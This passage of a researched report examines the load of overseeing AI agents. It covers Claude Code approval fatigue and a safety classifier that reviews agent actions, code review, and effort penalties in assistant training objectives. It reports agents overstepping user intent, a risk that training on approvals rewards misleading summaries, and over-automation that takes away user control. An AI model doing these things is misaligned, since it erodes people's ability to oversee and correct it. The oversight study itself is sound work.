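| The exact details as well | 23.4 s | 31.6 | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 38.6 s | 44.3 | 32.5% | 87.5% |
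| The same information, arranged to show the consequence | 33.2 s | 43.0 | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Counting decisions would give all four groups the same load. The group with the shortest description had the lightest workload and made the worst decisions, because they couldn't see what they needed to consider. An approval screen designed to minimise time or workload would have used that description.

Rearranging the information saved about five seconds per decision compared with the plain log. It may also have helped people catch unsafe requests, but with only 20 people per screen, that difference could be due to chance. The volunteers were unpaid and had no invoices of their own to protect.

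### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Coding agents are the best-documented case of frequent approvals. By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. By August the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if people look like poor reviewers, because both posts promote auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user.

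A high approval rate doesn't show that they are, because most requests may be safe. Let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful requests that a person rejects, and *f* the share of safe requests that they reject:

approval rate = 1 − *p* · *d* − (1 − *p*) · *f*

If 30 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves 97%. Someone who rejects 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but on average stops only about one of the harmful ones. Researchers can't distinguish these two reviewers from a log of approvals. The rise from 93% to 97% also doesn't show that users became less careful, since the agent may have made fewer harmful requests.

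To measure how often people catch harmful requests, researchers have to plant requests they know are harmful. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it was about. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

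Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not report whether the timing of the dangerous commands was random. If it wasn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The classifier missed 116 commands, and people stopped six of those. If the testers had reviewed everything after the classifier, the two together would have caught 943 commands instead of 937. People might do better if they saw only a few prompts, but the test did not include this.

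The testers also had less reason to be careful than a developer whose own code is at risk, so 13.6% may be too low for real work. A comparison on dangerous commands alone would favour a classifier that blocked everything. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents that Anthropic employees were using, and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic advised against replacing careful human review with auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure.

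In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an independent commentary with the same title as Anthropic's post, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests do not keep people safe. But Willison points out that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and wants more independent evidence for Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

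### Why people reject plans and approve commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. A plan is easier to judge, since it describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. But people may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't show how many harmful plans they would catch.

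Permission prompts usually give people much less information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. Even an attentive user can't tell whether the command is safe without opening the file.

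Many users avoid the permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point either bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. A log would show fewer decisions for these users, and their decision load probably did fall, but only because nobody was checking Claude Code's actions.

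Some users who approve actions automatically may still supervise the agent by interrupting it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. A count of answered prompts would not include those interruptions.

Reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to make developers more careful about approval prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely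 to approve without a close look than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much the developers used agents.

### Twice as much code to review

Reviewing code is usually harder than approving a command, because the reviewer has to understand what someone else's change does. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

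He and colleagues followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many requests to handle. The median request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the amount to read increased by more than the number of requests.

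| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, but approved about twice as many without comment by the end. Reviewers may have had a fixed amount of time for careful work and skimmed the other pull requests before approving them. Or they may have read those closely and had nothing to add, perhaps because the automated reviewer had already pointed out the obvious problems.

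One result suggests that reviewers were still paying attention. After adjusting for size, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than the same developer's other pull requests that month, and they received about 9% more human comments.

The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would not reveal defects that take longer to appear, or code that nobody at the company understands. Automated review expanded at the same time, so the stable share also doesn't show that the missing human reviews were unnecessary. The findings also come from a single company that set no limits on spending for commercial AI tools.

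*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers a wider range of projects, using public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. A few very productive people may therefore account for most of the gap.

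Chen and Stratton found that longer reviews can limit the gains from coding agents, but time is only part of the load. Someone who approves a change without comment may spend a minute on it and still be responsible if it fails.

### Tired of checking

BCG's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026) summarises the best-known survey of how this kind of work feels. Researchers at the consulting firm BCG and the University of California, Riverside surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), the yes-or-no question was whether workers had ever felt mentally tired from using or overseeing AI tools too much, "beyond one's cognitive capacity". Of those who used AI, 14% said yes.

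The researchers call this "AI brain fry". Their question covers both a single bad afternoon and daily exhaustion, and it requires people to identify the cause of their tiredness. A marketing manager who feels drained after eight hours of meetings and AI drafts can't easily tell how much of the tiredness came from the drafts.

The survey also compared workers by oversight, meaning how much direct monitoring they said their AI tools required (Search Engine Journal). In *'AI brain fry' is real*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that high oversight went with 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Julie Bedard, who co-authored the survey, told Rogelberg that people felt "there were too many decisions to make". In UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it's affecting your business* (2026), workers with brain fry reported 33% more decision fatigue and 39%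 more major errors than those without it.

These results fit the idea that decision load is tiring, but they can't show that oversight caused the fatigue. The same people rated both their oversight and their fatigue, and someone who is already exhausted may find that their tools need more watching. Demanding jobs may also involve more oversight and more fatigue. The figure for errors leaves out mistakes that workers didn't notice.

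Percentages based on ratings are also hard to interpret. A rise in average fatigue from 2.5 to 2.8 on a scale of 1 to 5 is a 12% increase, but with the same five answers numbered from 0 to 4, it would be a 20% increase. In its undated summary, BCG concludes only that AI tools "may be causing" the exhaustion.

Supervising AI can be demanding even when AI reduces the overall workload. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload. But 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half of all respondents reported both. The activities they most often found demanding were reviewing code they had not written, keeping track of changes across files and sessions, and not knowing whether the output was correct. Asking only about overall workload would have shown the benefit but not these demands.

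### Does oversight make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents weaken the abilities people need to supervise them. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so people approve most of them out of habit. Because the agent does the work, its user also gets less practice and knows less about the state of the task. When something goes wrong, the user is badly prepared to notice or fix it. The argument builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the observation that the more a system does, the less ready its operator is to take over.

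They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and train it on those approvals. But a tired user approves whatever looks plausible, so training could reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make the next mistake harder to catch. After interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern in *Let the Agent Do It?*. They note that someone who keeps approving an action may be doing so from fatigue instead of a lasting preference.

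Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew, which supports the claim about habit. But this happened within a single session, and the testers may have regained their alertness by the next morning. Mitchell and colleagues base their claim of lasting decline partly on the ChatGPT essay study by Kosmyna and colleagues, which is weak evidence of long-term harm. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk and do not test whether it happens.

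One reply to their argument is that people can supervise agents well if they have fewer decisions to make, at better moments. Mitchell and colleagues largely agree. They propose that agents request approval only when an action needs human judgement, and group related actions so people can review them together. Software could run the checks that need no judgement. They also recommend regular breaks, practice without AI, and planted errors to test whether reviewers are still alert. But they doubt that a better interface would be enough, because it can't make up for a long shift or a reviewer who doesn't know the subject.

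The timing of a check can matter more than the number of checks. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a model that places checks to minimise the expected time for a task, including the time to find a mistake, correct it and redo the steps that followed. If an agent goes wrong at step 4 of 30, it has to redo 27 steps if the user checks only at the end, but only seven if the user checks after step 10.

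Forty-eight people supervised agents and fixed the agents' mistakes, both with checks that the model placed and with a single check at the end. Tasks took 13.5% less time with the extra checks, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. Measuring load by the number of decisions would have made the extra checks seem more burdensome. The result depends on how often agents make mistakes, since people would have fewer errors to catch early with a more reliable agent. How an assistant can weigh such a check against the disruption to the person depends on the assistant's objective.

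Reducing the number of decisions does not always help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action. In the second group, a model approved some actions and participants decided on the rest. The third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

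| Who decided | Prompts per person | Average total time | Actions beyond the task that were stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18.0 | 142 s | 60% |
| A model first, then the person | 10.0 | 120 s | 54% |
| The person's own rules, then the person | 10.9 | 129 s | 40% |

Rules cut prompts by 39% but saved little or no time once Yan counted the time people spent setting them. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions until the prompts came. They then approved 67% of the requests that went beyond the task, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every request. Yan did not establish why the approval rate was higher. Setting the rules may have made people feel protected, but the groups were also not fully comparable, because Yan assigned later recruits only to the group with rules.

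Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. In the group that decided on every action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, although the task did not include it. The model approved eight of the 18 actions by itself and passed every action that went beyond the task to the person. People in the group with the model had 44% fewer decisions to make than those who decided on everything, and they stopped nearly as many of the unrequested actions.

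## How is human effort written into an assistant's objective?

Whether an assistant should interrupt someone with a question depends on how much work the question makes and how much it could prevent. Developers can write that trade-off into the assistance objective, which is the quantity they train or program an assistant to maximise when it helps a person. The general form is:

objective = task value − *λ* × human effort

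The second part is the effort term, whose weight, *λ*, sets how much task value is worth giving up to save one unit of effort. Suppose one travel plan is worth 100 points and a simpler one, which takes less time to read and check, is worth 90. If *λ* is 2 points per minute, the simpler plan scores higher as long as it saves the traveller more than 5 minutes. If *λ* is 0.5, it has to save more than 20 minutes.

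The size of the weight *λ* is hard to judge without its units. Even a *λ* of 0.0001 per token takes half a point off the score for a 5,000-token conversation, which is a large penalty when a perfect result earns one point.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The idea is older than large language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a program that read the email a user had open in Microsoft Outlook and could create a calendar appointment from it. A text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead, whichever had the highest expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities).

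The table gives invented values for each outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Create it | 1 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 |

If *p* is the probability that the user wants an appointment, creating one has an expected utility of *p*, asking has 0.8, and doing nothing has 1 − *p*. LookOut should therefore do nothing when *p* is below 0.2, ask when *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8, and create the appointment when *p* is above 0.8.

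Horvitz wanted these values to change with the situation, since an interruption is more disruptive when someone is absorbed in other work. If the value of asking fell to 0.6, LookOut would ask only when *p* was between 0.4 and 0.6. If it fell below 0.5, LookOut would never ask. Users could change the values or set the two thresholds themselves. LookOut also waited longer before offering help with longer messages, because people wanted time to read them first.

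LookOut's calculation has no separate effort term. The effort of answering is one reason asking is worth 0.8 in the table instead of 1. Separating effort from task value lets designers measure each one and adjust their relative weights.

Later researchers put the same trade-off into assistance games. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a version in which a human and a robot are both rewarded according to what the human wants, but the robot doesn't know at first what that is. If the human would rather avoid some work, that work lowers the robot's reward too. *AssistanceZero* (2025) used an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, and reports that early assistance games had around ten or fewer.

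Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) adapted the game to language models in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* and gave effort its own term in the reward. The reward is the value of the final result minus a penalty for reading questions, writing answers and receiving the wrong help. The user can set that penalty.

### When a question is worth its cost

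A simple case shows how such an objective decides between asking and guessing. Let the assistant's best guess be right with probability *p*. A wrong guess loses *L* points of task value, even after the person has put it right, and takes *r* minutes to repair. A question takes *q* minutes to read and answer, and for now the answer always settles the matter. If a correct result is worth *V*, the expected scores are:

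guessing: *V* − (1 − *p*)(*L* + *λr*)

asking: *V* − *λq*

The assistant should ask when the expected loss from guessing is greater than the cost of the question:

(1 − *p*)(*L* + *λr*) > *λq*

Suppose *p* is 0.8, a wrong guess loses 10 points and takes 8 minutes to repair, and a question takes 1 minute. The left side is 0.2 × (10 + 8*λ*), or 2 + 1.6*λ*, and the right side is *λ*. The left side is larger at every *λ*, so the assistant should always ask. Guessing leads to an average of 1.6 minutes of repair, so the one-minute question saves effort and protects the result. Raising *λ* to spare people's time would therefore strengthen the case for asking.

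The effort weight starts to matter when the expected repair time is shorter than the question:

| Probability that the guess is right | Expected repair time | When to ask |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.6 minutes | At every *λ* |
| 0.90 | 0.8 minutes | If *λ* is below 5 |
| 0.95 | 0.4 minutes | If *λ* is below about 0.83 |

Objectives that leave out repair time therefore make questions look worse than they are.

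The rule also assumes that the answer will be useful. If the person can settle the matter only half the time, a question prevents only half of the expected loss. In the first example, the left side falls to 1 + 0.8*λ*, and the assistant should ask only if *λ* is below 5. A question takes nearly as much effort from someone who doesn't know the answer as from someone who does.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, applied similar reasoning to robots that could ask a person to take the controls. They counted both a demonstration and the recovery from a failure as human time. In a simulated block-pushing task with 1,200 attempts, a demonstration counted as 1 unit. When they raised the penalty for a failure from 3 units to 7, the average number of demonstrations rose from 281 to 421.

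The researchers also had a real robot drive through a partly closed door 400 times, counting each failure as 5 units of human cost. The robot chose when to ask for demonstrations and used 142, for a total human cost of 442 units. A robot that received the same number of demonstrations all at the start had a total of 517 units because it failed 15 more times. Choosing when to ask therefore seems to have saved effort, although they ran each method only once.

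When a user makes a request in language, the assistant can interpret it in more than one way and could ask many different questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method, REVOIR, uses a language model to list what the user might mean and weight each meaning. It then simulates the user's answer to a question under different meanings and estimates how much the answer would improve the assistant's next action. This expected improvement is the value of information. The assistant asks only if this value exceeds the cost of the exchange.

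Many earlier systems chose the question that most reduced their uncertainty. That can waste effort, because an answer may be informative without changing what the assistant should do. For example, a trip planner could learn whether pupils prefer a red or blue coach, but the answer wouldn't affect the budget.

On a household planning task, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It scored about 6 percentage points higher than an assistant that always asked. In a question-answering task where users could easily correct the assistant, REVOIR often found that asking had no benefit. The simple rule gives the same result if a correction restores the full value and takes half a minute, because a guess that is right 80% of the time then needs an average of 0.1 minutes of repair,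 much less than the one minute a question takes.

The users in REVOIR's tests were language models, so the results show that the calculation works with simulated answers and assumed costs. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a related method in *Value of Information*, on tasks from flight booking to medical diagnosis. It matched or beat hand-tuned confidence thresholds, with gains of up to 1.36 points of utility where questions had a high cost. The cost of a question can also change during a task. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that methods of this kind all predict that timing should matter, but that none had measured its effect on long tasks.

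### A price per token

An assistant that calculates the value of each question has to simulate many answers before it can reply. Developers can instead train a model on conversations that they have scored with an effort term, so that it learns when to ask. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model, with this reward for a conversation:

reward = task score − min(*λ* × tokens, 1) + engagement score

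The token count covers what the user reads and writes, and weights both equally. In Imai and colleagues' measure, reading counts half as much as writing. The "min" caps the penalty at 1. A second language model scores engagement from 0 to 1.

Wu, Galley and colleagues set the penalty per token, *λ*, to 0.0001 for writing documents and 0.0005 for coding and mathematics. A 1,500-token conversation therefore loses 0.15 points if it is about a document and 0.75 if it is about code. The penalty stops growing at 10,000 tokens for documents and 2,000 for the other tasks. They chose the lower weight for documents because the lengths varied so much that a higher weight would often have pushed the penalty to its maximum.

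Scoring each reply separately would discourage questions, since a question uses tokens and doesn't complete the task. CollabLLM's training therefore scores each possible reply by the conversation that follows it. A user simulator and the model continue the conversation three times, for up to two more turns each time, and the average score of these continuations is the reply's reward.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model writes the code immediately and removes common words without asking whether the user wants that. The simulated user objects, and the final code is still wrong. CollabLLM first asks how the function should work and then writes code that passes every test. The original model's first reply scored higher on a reward for immediate helpfulness, but CollabLLM's question scored higher on a reward that accounted for later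 turns.

In tests with simulated users, the trained model did better work with less text. The table compares its best-known version, trained with online DPO, to the original model with and without instructions to ask questions and be concise. Task scores are out of 100.

| Task | Measure | Original | With instructions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Similarity to a target article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
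| Documents | Assistant tokens per conversation | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 |
| Code | Pass rate | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Code | Assistant tokens per conversation | 1,590 | 1,510 | 1,310 |
| Mathematics | Correct answers | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Mathematics | Assistant tokens per conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |

It is hard to tell how much of the saving came from the token penalty, because Wu, Galley and colleagues never removed it alone. They compared rewards calculated over different lengths of future conversation, and rewards with and without the token and engagement terms together. They also instructed the simulator to save effort by making vague requests at first, which makes an assistant's questions more useful than they would be to someone who writes a full request.

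The trained model also asked more unnecessary questions. In a separate test on short stories, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. But it also failed to answer 28% of the clear questions directly, compared with 10% for the original.

Wu, Galley and colleagues then ran a study with 201 people recruited online, who each wrote a document with one of the three assistants, chosen at random. People with CollabLLM spent 10.4% less time than those with the original model and 15.6% less than those whose assistant was told to ask questions. Conversations in the study averaged 28.4 minutes including breaks, so 10.4% is roughly three minutes. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model. One participant complained that CollabLLM had asked them to repeat information.

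This is better evidence than a token count because it measures real people's time. But everyone had to complete at least eight exchanges, so the study couldn't show whether CollabLLM would have let people finish in fewer. It also compared whole systems, so the saving could have come from the task score, the engagement score or the token penalty.

### A price for hard questions

Token count is a poor guide to how hard a question is to answer. "Which Python version do you use?" and "Which function causes the crash?" are about the same length, but the second may take an hour to answer. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead penalises questions according to their difficulty. The reward in its method, PPP, adds together scores for productivity, proactivity and personalisation, and the proactivity score is the term for user effort.

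The agent was trained on precise task descriptions that a language model had rewritten to be vague. For software problems, this cut the average description from 194 words to 11. The user simulator kept the precise version and sorted each of the agent's questions by how much effort it would take to answer.

| Effort | What the simulated user has to do | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Give information from the precise description | +0.05 once, if every question is this easy |
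| Medium | Think about it, then admit to not knowing | −0.1 per question |
| High | Look something up or inspect the code | −0.5 per question |

An agent that asks two easy questions gets a bonus of 0.05. If it also asks a third question that makes the user look through the code, it loses the bonus and gets −0.5. The training method limits the total reward to between 0 and 1, so penalties make little difference when the agent has failed the task.

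The personalisation score also affects how much an agent asks, because the simulated users had different preferences. If a user disliked all questions, asking even one lowered the score by a full point. Another kind of user wanted at least three questions.

Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, a 36-billion-parameter model, to find the functions in a program that need changing and to answer research questions from a collection of web pages. Their interaction score is the percentage of sessions in which the user's effort stayed low. A session also failed if the agent gave a wrong answer to a vague request without asking any questions, since the user would then have to find and correct the mistake.

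| Training | Software: task score | Software: interaction score | Research: task score | Research: interaction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 38.59 | 43.70 | 18.20 | 37.60 |
| Reward for the task only | 56.77 | 42.45 | 25.45 | 39.60 |
| PPP without the effort reward | 53.35 | 37.75 | 23.00 | 44.79 |
| Full PPP | 56.26 | 75.55 | 26.63 | 47.69 |

The effort reward doubled the interaction score on the software task, from 37.75 to 75.55, but added only about 3 points on the research task. Task scores did not fall on either task, so the agent seems to have reduced the simulated users' effort without doing worse work. The software result also held when other language models played the user, with interaction scores ranging from 74.85 to 89.45.

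When software requests were vague, the full agent learned to ask in all sessions, up from 50%, but it still seldom asked about precise requests.

In preliminary experiments with neither the penalty nor the bonus, the agent asked an average of 4.65 questions per session, of which 2.39 were good. The penalty reduced the total to 0.81, of which 0.72 were good, so it removed nearly all the bad questions but also about 70% of the good ones. Adding the bonus raised the number of good questions to 1.02. Some of the lost good questions may have been unnecessary even though they were easy to answer, so the drop doesn't prove that the agent had become too reluctant to ask.

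Thirty-three people with programming experience then tried to fix software problems using the PPP agent, the original Seed model or GPT-5. On average, they rated PPP 3.75 overall, the original 3.45 and GPT-5 3.79. PPP asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the other agents, and people thought the number of questions was about right in 79% of PPP's sessions.

However, PPP asked these people more high-effort questions than the other agents did, and more easy ones too. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to a gap between the effort the simulator estimated and the effort people experienced. Some participants also said that PPP asked too many questions, asked questions that were too general, or kept asking for details they couldn't provide. The study supports the claim that people liked working with PPP more than with the original model, but the reduction in effort was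 found only with simulated users.

### Predicting the reply before asking for it

An assistant can avoid a mistake by asking the user a question. It can also try to work out what the user would object to and fix it before showing them anything. Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do the latter in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*. Their method, CToM, is named after theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and want.

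In each round, the assistant can ask a question, write a draft or submit its last draft as final. If it writes a draft, it also predicts the user's reply. If the predicted reply contains a complaint, the assistant revises the draft, up to three times, before showing it. During training, a simulated user replies to all the drafts, including those the assistant didn't show, and the assistant learns to predict those replies more accurately.

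The effort term combines three counts from the visible conversation:

effort = 0.5 × (user turns ÷ maximum turns) + 0.1 × (user tokens ÷ user limit) + 0.4 × (assistant tokens ÷ assistant limit)

reward = task score − 0.01 × effort

Each token ratio is capped at 1, so effort runs from 0 to 1, as does the task score, and the penalty is at most 0.01. For writing, the limits are 6 turns, 2,000 user tokens and 900 assistant tokens, so one more turn adds less than 0.001 to the penalty.

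Such a small penalty can still affect training, because the method compares conversations. The assistant attempts each task four times, and the training program converts each reward to a z-score within that group. If all four attempts solve a maths problem, their rewards differ only in the effort penalty. With penalties of 0.002, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.008, the z-scores are about 1.16, 0.39, −0.39 and −1.16. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.1 would barely change these scores, because the standard deviation would grow with the penalties.

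When some attempts at a mathematics problem succeed and others fail, the difference in task score is at least a hundred times larger than any difference in the effort penalty. The penalty therefore mostly affects how equally correct attempts compare. Writing scores vary continuously and by small amounts, so even a hundredth of a point can matter.

Zeng and colleagues trained four versions of their assistant, so we can separate the effect of the penalty from that of learning to predict replies. The table shows the task score out of 100 and the average number of replies the user had to write after the first request.

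| Training included | Mathematics | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 77.19; 2.42 replies | 48.11; 3.29 replies | 18.07; 4.79 replies |
| Effort penalty only | 77.81; 2.28 replies | 46.98; 2.78 replies | 18.03; 4.69 replies |
| Prediction only | 82.16; 2.23 replies | 54.42; 2.98 replies | 19.18; 5.00 replies |
| Both | 79.62; 2.24 replies | 51.05; 2.57 replies | 19.08; 3.89 replies |

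The penalty alone barely changed the task scores. It cut the number of replies by 16% for coding, but by only 2% for writing. Learning to predict replies raised the scores on all three tasks, with or without the penalty. On its own, it did not reduce the user's work on the writing task, since every conversation ran to the six-turn limit. With both the penalty and reply prediction, users wrote 19% fewer replies on the writing task than with neither. The assistant may have needed to predict objections before it could use fewer turns without producing worse documents.

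All three scores were lower when the penalty was added to prediction, by 2.54 points for mathematics, 3.37 for coding and 0.10 for writing. These differences could be due to chance, given the uncertainty in the averages, but they are still a reason not to assume that the saving had no effect on the scores.

Zeng and colleagues left conversations that ended after the assistant's first message out of their reply counts, because these required no further input from the user. The counts therefore don't give the average effort across all conversations. They differ most from that average in mathematics, where many problems needed only one answer.

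Zeng and colleagues also left two simpler assistants out of the effort comparison. One had the same reward, including the effort penalty, but no predictions or hidden drafts. On writing, it produced one draft and stopped, and scored 17.92. Full CToM scored 19.08 but took 4.89 visible turns. They regard the single draft as a failure to collaborate, which is reasonable if users would have wanted changes. But the writing score measures word overlap with one reference article, and a real person may not find a gain of about one point in 100 worth four more replies.

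The choice of *λ* determines which of these two assistants has the higher reward. By a rough calculation from the published averages, CToM does at the researchers' weight of 0.01, despite its extra turns and text. The rewards would be equal at about 0.02, and at any higher weight the assistant that never consults the user would have the higher reward. Zeng and colleagues did not ask anyone what a turn was worth to them, so there is no particular reason to prefer 0.01 to 0.03.

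### Would more questions help?

CToM learned to ask few or no questions on two of the three tasks. Questions made up 0% of its actions in mathematics and 3% in coding, compared with 33% in writing. It may have stopped exploring other options too early in training, so Zeng and colleagues added a bonus for varying its choice among asking, drafting and submitting.

| Task | Questions as a share of actions, without and with the bonus | Task score, without and with the bonus |
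|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0% → 22% | 79.62 → 72.57 |
| Coding | 3% → 21% | 51.05 → 48.93 |
| Writing | 33% → 46% | 19.08 → 18.79 |

Scores fell on every task. They also fell when the researchers applied the bonus to the version trained without prediction or an effort penalty, so the drop doesn't depend on either. Only the drop in mathematics is clearly larger than chance would explain. That drop makes sense because the problems were fully stated and the user had little to add.

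The bonus rewarded variety, whether or not a question was useful. The experiment therefore shows that asking more often doesn't help by itself, but it doesn't show that the assistant found the best questions. In PPP's preliminary experiments, the version with both a penalty and a bonus asked a quarter as many questions as the version with neither, and 93% of its questions were good, compared with 51%. Both results fit the asking rule, in which a question is worthwhile only if its answer is likely to prevent a serious mistake.

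All of CToM's results come from simulated users. Zeng and colleagues call a study with people the most important next step, particularly to test whether the assistant can predict what real users will object to.

### One conversation under three formulas

The three effort terms can give very different scores to the same conversation. Suppose a user sends four messages totalling 150 tokens, and the assistant writes 1,500 tokens, including three separate questions. Two are easy to answer, but the third requires the user to look something up. The table scores this conversation and three altered versions of it, using CollabLLM's and CToM's settings for writing and PPP's penalties.

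| | CollabLLM | PPP | CToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversation | −0.165 | −0.5 | −0.0074 |
| The third question is easy too | −0.165 | +0.05 | −0.0074 |
| The assistant writes half as much | −0.090 | −0.5 | −0.0067 |
| The assistant asks all three questions at once | −0.165 | −0.5 | −0.0057 |

The sizes of the penalties are not directly comparable, because the rewards differ in their other parts and the training methods use the rewards differently. But the rows show what each formula encourages. CollabLLM's penalty falls by almost half when the assistant writes half as much, and PPP's disappears when the hard question becomes easy. CToM's falls most when the assistant groups its questions, which saves two turns.

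Each formula also leaves out some of the user's effort. CollabLLM and CToM penalize the easy and hard questions equally if they are the same length. PPP does not penalize the length of the assistant's answers, and apart from users' individual preferences, it gives the same bonus for ten easy questions as for one. CToM does not penalize hidden drafts because the user never reads them, although the user may have to wait while the assistant writes up to four versions.

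None of the formulas include the effort of checking an answer. A conversation gets the same effort score whether the user spends half an hour verifying a short answer before accepting it or accepts it at a glance. CollabLLM and CToM count the tokens or turns added by a message that points out an error, but not the effort of fixing the error in another program. PPP's training reward has no penalty for correction messages, although its interaction score does count a wrong answer that the agent gave without asking.

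## Does penalising human effort make assistants automate too much?

An assistant that never consults anyone would score well on many effort terms, because it takes up little of the user's time before it delivers a result. Penalising effort could therefore encourage over-automation, in which an assistant does or decides more than serves the person. The person may get a worse result, fail to learn a skill, or lose control they wanted to keep.

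An effort penalty can cause this if developers leave repair out of the count. The asking rule, (1 − *p*)(*L* + *λr*) > *λq*, then becomes:

(1 − *p*)*L* > *λq*

In the earlier example, the assistant's guess is right 80% of the time, a wrong guess loses 10 points and takes 8 minutes to repair, and a question takes 1 minute. The left side is now 2 and the right side is *λ*, so the assistant stops asking once *λ* passes 2. When repair time is counted, it should ask at every *λ*. The table compares the two choices at a *λ* of 3.

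| | Ask | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| Effort that the objective counts | 1 minute | 0 minutes |
| Effort that the person makes, on average | 1 minute | 1.6 minutes |
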